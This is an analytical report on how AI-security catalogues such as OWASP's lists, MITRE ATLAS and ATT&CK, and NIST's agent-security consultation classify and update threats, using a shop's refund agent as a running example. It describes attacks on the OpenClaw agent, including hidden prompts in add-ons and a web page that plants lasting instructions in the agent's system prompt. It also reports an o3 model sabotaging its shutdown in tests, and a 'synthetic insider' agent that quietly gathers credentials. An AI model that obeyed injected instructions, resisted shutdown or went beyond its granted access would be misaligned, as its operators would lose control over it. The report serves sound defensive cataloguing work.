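### Why sorting can't reveal a new category

If the shop published an account of how raising the model's temperature led to a wrong refund, a classifier limited to OWASP's categories would probably file it under Misinformation, because the model produced a wrong amount. A thousand such reports would push Misinformation up the list, but readers who saw only the totals would not learn that a changed setting was the cause.

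The remedy is to let the classifier answer "none of these", or to record how well each label fits, and then have people read the incidents that fit poorly. If several of those incidents have the same cause, the catalogue may need a new entry for it.

OWASP recognised some new risks in 2026 but put them into existing entries. For example, instructions hidden in images or audio went under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by assistants went under Improper Output Handling. Respan reports that the leads thought thin new categories would have fragmented the list without any benefit. That is sensible for a list with ten places, but it means that the absence of a new category isn't evidence that the incidents contained nothing new.

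### Four attacks on one agent

MITRE examined far fewer cases in more detail. In February 2026 it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on its users' systems without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) describes four cases from a ten-day period. The last column of the table gives the OWASP category that seems closest to each case as a whole.

| Date | What researchers found or demonstrated | Closest OWASP category |
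|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet. A researcher could read stored credentials and take over the agent's container by giving it instructions in the chat. | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 26 January | A "skill", an add-on for the agent, contained a hidden prompt that could make it run an attacker's code. Flaws in the registry helped the skill look trustworthy, with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. | Supply Chain |
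| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could change the agent's configuration, turn off requests for confirmation and let commands run on the user's computer. | No close match |
| 3 February | A web page imitated the markers that control the model. The agent then ran a script that added lasting instructions to its later system prompts. | Prompt Injection |

Prompt injection appears only once when each case gets a single label, even though the attacker's instructions reached the model in three of the four cases. MITRE divided each attack into steps and matched the steps to ATLAS techniques. It lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the most common techniques, along with tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration. This is some evidence that labelling explains OWASP's low count, but four cases cannot show how large the effect is.

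Breaking an attack into steps makes it easier to see which steps don't match an existing technique and need a new description. MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table doesn't mark which seven they are. MITRE also says in the same passage that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere, so "unique" may mean only that its ATLAS catalogue had not described them before.

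The investigation also found threats for which MITRE had no advice yet. MITRE lists the mitigations for a change to an agent's configuration, an escape to the host computer and a malicious link as "Still Under Investigation". Listing a threat at that stage can still be useful, because an organisation that knows its agent's confirmations can be turned off can at least monitor that setting.

MITRE's claims about likelihood have much less support. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes the common techniques as chokepoints that adversaries rely on. But researchers found or demonstrated all four attacks, and researchers tend to publish what is new or striking. The cases show that these techniques work against OpenClaw, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals use them.

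### What 1,196 failures in public projects add

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026) treated misfits similarly in a much larger set, which also included failures without an attacker. The set contained 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers share code and discuss bugs. Filtering about 7,000 GitHub search hits left 467 bug reports and proposed code changes from 229 projects. Each report or change contained at least one suitable failure, and most contained several.

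The researchers first derived a list of failure types from the papers, then tried to apply it to the GitHub cases. They set aside every case that matched no type. If several of these cases shared a mechanism, they added a type and rechecked the earlier cases. They stopped when the unmatched cases no longer had mechanisms in common. The final list has 65 types and also records whether the cause was in the agent, outside it or in both. A refund call with an amount the model got wrong would count as tool misuse, while a valid call to a payment service that was down would be an external failure.

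#### How well the coders agreed

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was only 0.3 to 0.4 in early trials, so the researchers rewrote their definitions. A second person then labelled 150 of the GitHub failures without seeing the existing labels. This time kappa was 0.71 for the source of the failure and 0.65 for its type.

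Those values are respectable for a choice among 65 types, but two careful people still disagreed fairly often. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed more closely with the first coder, with a kappa of 0.81 for the GitHub types. Software, including a language model, had suggested candidate labels during the coding, which may explain the closer match, so the agreement between the two people is a better guide to how reliable the labels are.

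#### What papers and bug reports each contain

| Failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Input has the wrong format | 0% | 5.4% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure while carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |

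As with OWASP's vote and incident data, the problems experts wrote about differed from those practitioners recorded. A few unusual projects don't explain the difference in the last row, which stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points in several checks, including one that excluded the ten projects that had contributed most.

Bad planning seldom produces an error message that a developer could paste into a bug report, so a low count in those reports doesn't show that it is rare in practice. Li and colleagues warn that their percentages describe the failures visible in each source, and they don't use them to estimate how often agents fail in each way.

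Of the GitHub failures, 771 arose while the agent was carrying out an action, and 61% of those had a cause outside the agent. Developers who respond to every failed tool call by changing the prompt or the model will therefore often be working on the wrong part.

The study also compared its types with MAST, an earlier list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. It found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The researchers then examined 50 failures individually and judged that 39 did not fit MAST, while the comparison by type had predicted 33. The two methods gave the same answer for only 36 of the 50, so 63% is a rough figure.

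Li and colleagues tested their list by freezing it and applying it to 69 failures from 12 later papers. All but one matched an existing type. The exception was "context collapse", which they regard as a candidate for a new type. This is encouraging, but the test used only papers, so it doesn't show that bug reports would fit equally well.

### How many mechanisms has nobody recorded yet?

Two statistical formulas can estimate what a collection of incidents has missed. Ecologists use them to estimate how many species a survey overlooked. The formulas require only the number of incidents and the number of mechanisms that appear once or twice.

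Suppose a catalogue team has studied 200 incidents. Twelve mechanisms appeared exactly once, six appeared exactly twice and the rest appeared more often. These figures are invented. The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next incident will involve a mechanism the team has never seen:

P(new) ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

where f₁ is the number of mechanisms seen once and n is the number of incidents. To see why this works, imagine that the team read the 200 reports in random order. The last report would have surprised them only if its mechanism appeared nowhere else in the pile, and that is true of 12 reports out of 200. The next report should surprise them about as often.

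A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen mechanisms, where f₂ is the number seen twice:

unseen ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

The true number could be much higher, because there may be a great many extremely rare mechanisms. Together, the two estimates suggest that the missing mechanisms cause about 6% of incidents and that each causes 0.5% or less on average. The team might reasonably keep studying incidents, but it should expect to read about 17 more reports for each new mechanism at first, and more later.

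Both results depend on how the team divides incidents into mechanisms. If a second coder decided that six of the 12 rare mechanisms were variants of common ones, f₁ would fall to 6. The chance of a new mechanism would halve to 3%, and the minimum number unseen would fall from 12 to 3. Given the level of disagreement that Li and colleagues found, a team should calculate the estimates separately for each coder's labels.

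The formulas also assume that incidents are independent draws from a stable set of mechanisms, but often they aren't. Several inference engines had the same flaw because they shared a piece of copied code, and finding it once led people to look for it elsewhere. A new kind of tool can also create mechanisms that didn't exist when the team collected its 200 incidents.

### Failures that never enter the record

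Silent failures are a more serious problem for these estimates. The formulas can account for mechanisms that are missing from the records because they are rare, but not for those that occur constantly but go unnoticed.

Suppose a changed setting causes 1,000 wrong refunds a year across many shops. Staff notice one in 1,000 of them and report a tenth of those they notice. A crash in the payment tool happens only 20 times a year, but staff notice 90% of the crashes and report half of those. With these invented figures, the expected numbers of records per year are:

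- changed setting: 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1
- crash: 20 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9

The crash would appear in the record 90 times as often as the wrong refunds, although the refunds are 50 times as common. If nobody noticed the wrong refunds, even a million incident reports would not include one, and the Good-Turing estimate could fall almost to zero while the errors continued.

The shop can get around this by checking refunds at random instead of waiting for complaints. If 1% of its refunds are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one:

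1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A reviewer would have to compare each refund with the customer's message and the order record. This takes time, but the chance of finding a failure would then depend on how often it happens and whether the reviewer can recognise it, rather than on whether anyone complained. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts had the same advantage.

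## Who may propose an entry, and what evidence must it have?

If the shop discovers the raised temperature by checking a random sample of refunds, it may want to warn other companies. It can respond when an official body asks the public for information, or send a proposal to a community catalogue. The bodies require very different evidence, and some would not accept a submission from the shop however good its evidence was.

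### NIST's public call

NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, put a long list of questions to the public on 8 January 2026 and accepted answers until 9 March. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concerns agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, so an agent that pays refunds qualifies and a chatbot that only talks does not. It concentrates on risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system:

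- attacks on the model through its training data or through what it reads while running, such as prompt injection
- models in which somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor
- models that nobody has compromised but that still endanger a system, for example by meeting the letter of a goal and defeating its purpose

In several questions, NIST invited people to name what existing lists lack. It asked which threats are unique to agents, which arise when several agents work together, how the threats have changed, and where established cybersecurity practice may not suit agents. It did not want general comments on the security of generative AI, or comments on using agents to carry out cyberattacks. Flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, were outside its focus.

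The injected delivery note clearly fits this scope, but LiteLLM's faulty counter doesn't, because it is an ordinary bug. The raised temperature is harder to place, because nobody attacked the model and the model had no goal of its own. The shop could argue that it belongs with uncompromised models that cause harm. It could also simply submit the case, since NIST welcomed relevant information that its questions did not cover.

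The question closest to configuration drift is about the risks of patching and updating agents. NIST left it off the list of nine questions that it asked respondents with little time to answer first. The list seems to have guided some of the answers. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, indexes the questions that each filing addressed. OpenAI and the security company CrowdStrike, in one of its two filings, answered the nine priority questions and the same three others. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, did address the question on updates.

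### Which gaps the respondents named

Wallsten and Oh Lam count more than 80 substantive filings. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of writing a new one. Filers largely agreed that indirect prompt injection is the top threat and that nobody should rely on the model to refuse. Two think tanks cited attacks that adapt to a defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. Like OWASP's vote, the filings are evidence of what specialists worry about.

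The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services, chose a different top threat. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) argues that the most pressing problem is people's habit of giving agents their own passwords, keys and session cookies. The logs then show only the person, so an investigator cannot tell whether the person or the agent acted. Members of the foundation's working group report that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. NIST had asked for threats distinct from those facing traditional software, and password sharing predates AI agents, so a respondent who followed the question strictly might have left it out.

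The foundation also compared its work with SAFE-MCP, which catalogues attacks on MCP in the same layout as ATT&CK. SAFE-MCP lists more than 80 techniques, but only six are for obtaining credentials, while the foundation's group has counted more than 20 of that kind. Some of that difference may come from how finely each group divides the techniques.

The OpenID Foundation also notes that current identity systems cannot distinguish between two agents that use the same model but behave quite differently because they have different system prompts. It argues that an agent's identity should include its behavioural configuration, and asks whether an agent should keep its identity after an update. If that configuration included the temperature, the shop's agent running at 1.5 would no longer match the agent the shop approved, and the payment service could refuse it.

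Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, writes for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and is more concerned with what agents might do by themselves. The threats in this filing include the "synthetic insider", an agent with legitimate access that gradually collects data and credentials through steps that are each permitted, and group behaviour that tests of one agent at a time would not reveal. For example, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, created a new "religion" and new malware that no designer had intended. Mallah adds that existing frameworks don't settle whose instructions prevail when the user, the developer, the platform and other agents disagree.

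The foundation's filing describes agents at work in real companies but doesn't name them, so outsiders cannot check the stories. Mallah's filing cites public results that anyone can look up, but many come from laboratories. In one, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 test runs. That result shows what a model can do under test conditions, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in a business.

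Respondents also disagreed about what companies should have to disclose. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance. Mallah wants mandatory incident reports for systems above a certain capability or scale, because organisations have systematic reasons not to disclose incidents. The outcome matters for a catalogue that accepts only published cases, because voluntary disclosure limits what it can contain.

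In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls unsafe configuration a critical class of operational risk. Its examples are agents that run without robust authentication or beyond the limits of their design, which can turn a small prompt manipulation into a wider breach. These settings could be unsafe from the start, so the filing supports an entry on bad configuration more than one on departures from an approved configuration.

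In May, NIST published its own account of the answers, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Agreement helps an agency set priorities but is less useful for finding gaps, because a threat that every respondent mentions is probably in the catalogues already. A summary of what most respondents said could easily leave out the foundation's remark about configuration and identity.

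### What the incident workshop led to

NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. It had invited people to identify gaps in current guidance, discuss how to define and classify incidents, and point out new types of incident beyond cybersecurity. The speakers came from companies such as Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Google, and from MITRE and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI.

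NIST already planned to deal with misuse and malfunction separately from attacks. According to its opening-session slides, *AI Incident Management*, the work on misuse and malfunction was to focus on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". A shop's €400 loss on a kettle would fit the word "malfunction" but has little to do with national security or public safety.

Participants gave several reasons why evidence about AI incidents is poor. ExecutiveGov reports that an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce an incident. Much of the technical record belongs to model providers, cloud companies and resellers, and the organisation that suffered the harm may have no contractual right to see it. Participants asked for common incident report formats and consistent terms, which would make it easier to compare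 a new case with an existing catalogue entry.

The workshop report, NIST IR 8621, promises a standing community that will collect lessons from incidents, and a review of NIST's guidance on logs and information sharing. It sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

The most concrete result so far is the October guidance on agents that take uninstructed actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance builds on the workshop. It also addresses a complaint that Anthropic and Microsoft made in March in response to NIST's public call, that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. By October the agencies had added the "SI control incident", in which the AI system is the source of the problem. The timing doesn't prove that the two filings caused the change, but it shows that a gap raised in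 a public comment can be addressed in an official definition within about seven months.

Before publication, the agencies got feedback from Task Group 8, part of NIST's AI consortium. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. That may be one reason the document has so little advice for outsiders whose systems an agent breaks into.

### Who does not answer

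The index by Wallsten and Oh Lam lists about 70 filings. Most came from technology companies, security vendors, trade associations and research groups. A few came from organisations that mainly use AI, including JPMorgan Chase, and one from California's privacy regulator. The index lists none from hospitals, retailers or consumer groups. It is incomplete, since it omits the Future of Life Institute, but the missing filings would have to be very unusual to change the overall mix.

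Many respondents have products or standards to promote. Okta, which sells identity management, asked NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities", and the OpenID Foundation recommended its own OpenID Federation standard. Their advice may well be right, but Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that the design NIST chooses will become the default for every other company, so vendors have a commercial reason to describe the threats their products address. Vendors would gain little from reporting that someone changed a model's temperature setting.

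The shop has reasons to stay silent too. NIST posted every relevant comment "without change or redaction" and warned people to leave out confidential information. A useful account of the wrong refunds would include the shop's settings, its losses and the weeks it took to notice the errors, all published under the shop's name.

Antitrust law may also discourage some companies from sharing evidence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* discusses a 2014 US policy statement, which says that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement defines that information mainly through indicators such as file hashes and malicious web addresses. The institute wants the definition to include patterns of prompt injection and signatures of poisoned data. Without that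 change, a cautious lawyer could advise a company not to share them.

Other companies report nothing in response to a public call because they don't know that anything has happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* summarises a NIST study which found that organisations struggle with logs scattered across many systems and with detecting gradual losses of performance.

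### ATT&CK wants a real attack

The community catalogues accept proposals all year. Of the main ones, MITRE's ATT&CK, the older counterpart to ATLAS, has the strictest rules. MITRE's *Contribute* page, which sets out those rules, limits ATT&CK to behaviour observed in real malicious attacks. It excludes hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a laboratory, and anything seen only in red-team exercises, in which hired testers play the attacker.

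MITRE requires a proposer to describe the behaviour, cite evidence that real adversaries have used it, name the closest existing techniques and explain how the behaviour differs from them. It also asks which entries the proposer checked. Many contributions strengthen an existing entry instead of adding a new one, and MITRE warns that it cannot reply to everyone.

Asking proposers about existing entries is an easy way to prevent duplicates, and it also makes them look for a real difference in mechanism. A proposer who had to write out that difference would be less likely to file a poisoned tool description under "Supply Chain Compromise", the mismatch that MCP-38 warns about.

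The attack on LiteLLM would meet ATT&CK's standard of evidence, because real criminals uploaded the malicious packages and two organisations published accounts of it. ATT&CK would probably not add a new technique for it, since it already covers compromised supply chains.

### ATLAS admits research and labels it

ATLAS also accepts techniques that no criminal has used. Since September 2025, MITRE ATLAS has included a field called "Technique Maturity" in its data, with three possible values:

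- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The table applies ATT&CK's evidence rule and these definitions to cases from earlier sections. The resulting labels are judgements and don't come from MITRE.

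| Case | ATT&CK's evidence rule | ATLAS label that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM packages | Met, because real attackers published them | Realized |
| Router that took cryptocurrency from the researchers' wallet | Probably met, because the thief was real even though the wallet was bait | Realized |
| ShadowMQ flaw in inference engines | Not met, because Oligo demonstrated the attack but named no victim | Demonstrated |
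| Poisoned chat template | Not met, because the evidence comes from experiments | Feasible, perhaps demonstrated |
| Employee who raised the temperature | Not met, because there was no adversary | None |

### OWASP asks for persuasion

OWASP takes proposals in the open, but proposers must persuade the project's leads and voters to add a new risk. A documented attack helps but isn't essential, and several risks on the agentic list came without a named incident.

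The main obstacle to adding a risk to a Top 10 is the fixed number of entries. ATT&CK and ATLAS can add a technique without removing another, but a new risk in a Top 10 has to replace an existing entry or be covered under one. Instructions hidden in images and audio, for example, are now covered under Prompt Injection, so they have no separate identifier for tracking.

### Too late or too long

A strict evidence rule protects readers from speculation, but it also means they must wait until somebody has suffered an attack, noticed it, worked out what happened and published the result. The delay is longest for attacks that are hard to notice, which are also the ones readers most need to be warned about. For example, criminals could use a poisoned chat template for a year before anyone had the public evidence that ATT&CK requires.

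A loose rule has costs too, and a small calculation shows where they come from. Let C be the cost of testing for one entry, L the loss if the attack succeeds and p the chance that it will happen to an unprepared company. If the test leads to a complete fix, it pays for itself when

p × L > C

For example, if a test costs €500 and a failure would cost a shop €20,000, the shop should test for any failure with a chance above 2.5%. At the same test price, a hospital that could lose €2 million should test for any failure with a chance above 0.025%. Most of the hospital's list would therefore be a waste of money for the shop, and it would be dangerous for the hospital to rely on the shop's shorter list.

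The calculation treats each entry separately, but a team's time is limited. Testing 200 speculative entries would cost the shop €100,000. A team that can afford to test only 40 will have to choose, and without information about the evidence for each entry, it may well choose those with the most alarming names.

### Do evidence labels solve the problem?

They largely do. Labels let a catalogue publish a technique early without implying that criminals already use it. They also let each reader set a different threshold, whereas ATT&CK's rule sets one for everybody. For example, the shop might test only for realized techniques and the hospital might include demonstrated ones.

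The labels don't show how likely an attack is, however. "Realized" covers both a technique that one criminal used once and a technique that criminals use every day. "Feasible" may describe an attack that needs a laboratory's resources or one that a novice could copy from the paper. Readers who use the labels to rank attacks by probability will sometimes get the order wrong, especially for stealthy attacks, which can be in use long before anyone can prove it.

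Labels also get lost when people copy from a catalogue. A crosswalk usually lists only names and identifiers. A coverage percentage counts a feasible technique and a realized one equally, so a vendor could truthfully claim to cover 80% of a catalogue and still miss most of the attacks that have happened.

The scale's most serious limitation for drift is that a technique becomes "realized" only when a threat actor uses it. An accident could cost a thousand shops money, with public records of every case, and still have no place on the scale. This fits ATLAS, which covers only attacks, but another catalogue that borrowed the labels would inherit the restriction. It would do better to record the strength of the evidence separately from whether an adversary was involved.

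### A proposal on configuration drift

Suppose the shop proposes this entry: "An agent runs with settings that differ from those its operator approved, and nobody notices." The shop can cite its own records, the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, and Anthropic's postmortem on its coding agent, although Anthropic itself had approved the changes described in the postmortem. The postmortem would probably satisfy even the strict rules of *FailureAtlas*.

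The ATT&CK team would reject the proposal as written because neither the shop's employee nor Anthropic was an adversary. The Grok case comes closer to qualifying because somebody bypassed a review, but the proposer would need evidence of a malicious attack and would have to explain why no existing technique covers it.

ATLAS already covers part of the idea with its "Modify AI Agent Configuration" technique, which dates from the September 2025 release. The malicious link that switched off OpenClaw's confirmations is good evidence for that technique. The shop's records of its settings and wrong refunds are out of scope because an employee raised the temperature setting. If an intruder had raised it, the shop could submit the same records as a case study.

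OWASP has no such objection, because its agentic list already includes accidents. But the proposal would have to compete with dramatic risks such as Rogue Agents, and the incident data would not help much, since a classifier would probably have filed the wrong refunds under Misinformation. The proposal would most likely become a sentence or two in an existing entry. Auditors could at least cite that, but nobody could use the entry to count cases of drift.

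The shop would probably do better with CWE, which doesn't require an adversary and accepted CWE-1434 without a clear public example. It would have to rewrite its proposal to describe a flaw instead of an event, such as "the product does not check its running configuration against the approved one". Its best evidence would be a dated copy of the approved settings, a copy of the settings in use when the refunds went wrong, and proof that the software accepted the difference without a warning.

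## How is a catalogue kept up to date?

If MITRE accepts the shop's proposal and gives configuration drift its own CWE number, somebody will have to maintain the entry as products and attacks change. Adding an entry rarely causes trouble for people who already use a catalogue, but changing an old one can, because their test plans, alerts and audit reports refer to it.

### Six ways to change a catalogue

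| Change | Example | What happens to an old reference |
|---|---|---|
| Add | ATLAS gained AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) in early 2026. | Nothing |
| Widen | OWASP's Prompt Injection entry now includes injections that persist in an agent's memory. | It still works, but an old test may cover only part of the entry. |
| Rename | ATLAS's LLM Plugin Compromise became AI Agent Tool Invocation in 2025. | The identifier still leads to the right entry. |
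| Merge | OWASP folded Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption. | The reader needs a note saying where the entry went. |
| Split | ATT&CK's Defense Evasion became two tactics in 2026. | Somebody has to decide which half applies. |
| Retire | ATT&CK stopped using its Data Sources, which described where to look for signs of an attack, in 2025. | It leads to something marked as out of use. |

The ATLAS technique's old name, LLM Plugin Compromise, suggested that an attacker had to break into an add-on. In the shop's case, the refund tool works correctly and the attacker only has to get the agent to call it, so an analyst could easily have decided that the technique didn't apply. MITRE ATLAS listed the new name as an update to an existing technique and kept the identifier AML.T0053, so anyone who tagged an incident with that number before the change can still look it up.

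OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage (LLM07:2025) to Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) and widened its scope. A shop that tested its agent for the old risk probably tried to make it repeat its standing instructions. The new entry also covers the description of the agent's refund tool, which might reveal that refunds of up to €500 need no approval. A fraudster who learned this would know how much to ask for. Passing the 2025 test therefore doesn't show that the agent would pass in 2026, even though the new entry is clearly the old one's successor.

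The ATT&CK split was larger. Defense Evasion had become the catalogue's most bloated tactic, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a guide from a security vendor. MITRE replaced it with Stealth, for adversaries who hide from a company's defences, and Defense Impairment, which it describes as direct interference with defensive systems. If somebody hides fraudulent refunds by keeping them small enough to look ordinary, the shop has to search through normal-looking refunds. If they switch off the refund log instead, the shop has to get it working again and find out what it missed. Some techniques serve both aims, so MITRE lists them under both tactics.

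MITRE uses three terms for entries that leave ATT&CK. A revoked entry has a replacement, a deprecated one is out of use without a replacement, and a deleted one is no longer in the data. Revocation is the most convenient for readers because software can follow the pointer to the replacement. In April 2026, for example, MITRE revoked the industrial technique Default Credentials and replaced it with a sub-technique of the new Insecure Credentials technique.

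Deprecation can be temporary. In October 2026, MITRE brought back a mobile technique, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, that had last appeared in a version from 2022. If MITRE had given its number to another technique in the meantime, a search of old reports by that number would have mixed up the two.

### One number, three risks

The numbers in OWASP's language-model list are also ranks, so they change meaning when the order changes. Respan traces them through all three editions:

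| Identifier | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |

Only LLM01, Prompt Injection, has meant the same thing throughout.

Suppose an auditor tested the shop's agent in March 2026 and wrote "LLM07: passed". An insurer who reads this in October against the new list will think the auditor checked for false answers, such as a wrong refund amount, when the test was for leaked instructions. Detection rules can be misread in the same way. If the shop has an LLM07 alarm for replies that contain part of the system prompt, a dashboard with the 2026 names will list it under Misinformation. The shop will seem to monitor for misinformation when it doesn't,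 and no error message will appear because LLM07 is still a valid identifier.

OWASP's full identifiers include the year, as in LLM07:2025, which removes ambiguity about the edition. People tend to leave the year out, so Respan advises recording the edition with every finding. Keeping the identifier separate from the rank would be a better remedy. MITRE does this in its yearly Top 25 of dangerous software weaknesses, where each weakness keeps its CWE number whatever its rank.

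One ATT&CK identifier changed meaning when MITRE reassigned TA0005 from the old Defense Evasion tactic to Stealth. Defense Impairment got a new identifier, TA0112. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company had 40 alerts a month under TA0005, including 12 about attempts to switch off security software. After the change, the same attacks would produce 28 alerts under TA0005 and 12 under TA0112. A manager who watched only TA0005 would see a 30% fall, although, as D3 Security points out, no adversary changed their behaviour on the day of the release.

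If MITRE had replaced TA0005 with two new identifiers, every rule and report that used it would have broken. Fixing them would have taken more work, but engineers would have noticed the change. Reusing TA0005 kept most rules and reports running but risked some people never learning that its meaning had narrowed. In an audit, I would rather have the broken rules, because people are more likely to question a missing result than a wrong one.

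Software can handle a rename or a merge by itself, because each old identifier has one successor. A split is harder because the old identifier has more than one. T1211, for example, used to mean exploiting a flaw to evade defences. It now covers only exploits used for hiding, and the new T1687 covers those used to damage a defence. An old record that contains only "T1211" doesn't show which happened, so somebody has to check the original alert, if it still exists. OWASP's Insecure Plugin Design was also split, partly into Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and partly into Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from.

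A company's security software can force it to start using a catalogue's new version. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a help page for its security software, explains that users who create or edit a custom rule can choose only version 19 labels. A company that updates its rules gradually will therefore have both old and new labels for a while.

### Changelogs and files for software

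A company with hundreds of rules needs an exact list of what changed. MITRE publishes two changelogs with each major ATT&CK release, one for people to read and one in JSON for software. Each entry also has its own version number, which might go from 1.0 to 1.1 after a small revision or to 2.0 after a large one. Correcting a typo doesn't change the number. When MITRE split Defense Evasion, it added a crosswalk from old identifiers to new ones, which D3 Security recommends starting with.

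MITRE publishes all ATLAS data in a single file, ATLAS.yaml, with a changelog alongside. It also offers the data in STIX, a common format for exchanging information about threats. For ATT&CK, MITRE lists a tool called ATT&CK Sync that helps organisations bring new versions into their own systems.

These files can contain errors. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), a file that marks changed techniques on a chart, gives several techniques the comment "patche", apparently a cut-off form of "patches". A person would barely notice the error, but a program that looked for the exact word "patches" would skip those techniques and report no change to them.

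With such files, the shop could update its records like this:

1. Store the catalogue's version with every finding, test and alarm.
2. When a new version comes out, compare the changelog with the identifiers the shop uses.
3. Let software follow renames and merges.
4. Have a person reread every finding whose entry MITRE or OWASP has split or widened.
5. Keep the old label next to the new one, so that an auditor can check the decision.

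### Crosswalks with a date on them

A crosswalk is harder to maintain than a catalogue because a change on either side can make it wrong. The 2025 edition of OWASP's language-model list had links to other frameworks under each entry. In 2026, as Invicti describes, OWASP replaced them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks at stated versions:

- from MITRE: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
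- from NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI
- from OWASP itself: the agentic Top 10, a list of data security risks, and a system for scoring AI vulnerabilities
- from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association: the AI Controls Matrix

Stating the framework versions keeps the mapping correct for those versions, and Invicti says it keeps the references from drifting as the frameworks change. But the stated versions get older, and ATT&CK version 20 came out ten weeks after OWASP published the appendix on 3 August 2026. A reader can see from the stated versions that the appendix predates version 20 and check the affected rows, which they wouldn't know to do with an undated link.

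Using one list as a hub saves a great deal of work. If the editors of n catalogues wrote a separate crosswalk for every pair, they would need

n(n − 1) / 2

of them, or 45 for the ten catalogues here. With OWASP's list in the middle, nine are enough. The drawback is that matches through a hub are unreliable. An ATLAS technique and a CWE weakness may both map to Excessive Agency even though one is about calling a refund tool and the other about a missing authorisation check. A reader who concludes that they are equivalent has lost the difference that makes them useful.

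In September, OWASP released a separate, larger crosswalk, which its *Resources Library* describes as mapping 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), a research centre funded by its member companies, also maintains mappings between ATT&CK and security products. CTID says these need continual revision because ATT&CK has a new major version twice a year and vendors constantly change what they sell.

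### Monthly, twice a year, or every few years

| Catalogue | Release schedule |
|---|---|
| ATLAS | 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025, and monthly releases since 2026 |
| ATT&CK | Every April and October since late 2020, with smaller corrections in between |
| OWASP's language-model list | Editions in 2023, November 2024 and August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Work began in 2022, publication in October 2026 |

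In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced MITRE's move to monthly releases for ATLAS. Before the move, ATLAS had averaged one update every three months, with one gap of seven months. The ATT&CK dates come from MITRE's *Version History* and the notes for version 20.

If releases are evenly spaced and a new technique is ready for publication at a random moment, it waits half the interval between releases on average. That is about two weeks for ATLAS, three months for ATT&CK and ten months for OWASP's list at its latest interval. The wait can be much longer for a formal standard. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so an attack discovered just after the publication of ISO/IEC 27090 might not be considered until 2031.

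Frequent updates don't suit every user. A bank can employ somebody to read the ATLAS changelog every month, but a small shop probably can't. The shop can ignore new techniques for a while with little harm, but renames and splits make its existing records wrong. A sensible schedule would publish additions monthly and save structural changes for one or two announced dates a year. ATT&CK already comes close to handling structural changes this way, since its minor versions contain corrections but usually no new content.

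MITRE also publishes ATLAS Rapid Response Reports, which are faster than any regular release. According to Cunningham and Dotter, they are meant to get advice to defenders soon after a major event, and the first came from the project behind the monthly schedule.

### Can a slow standard refer to a fast list?

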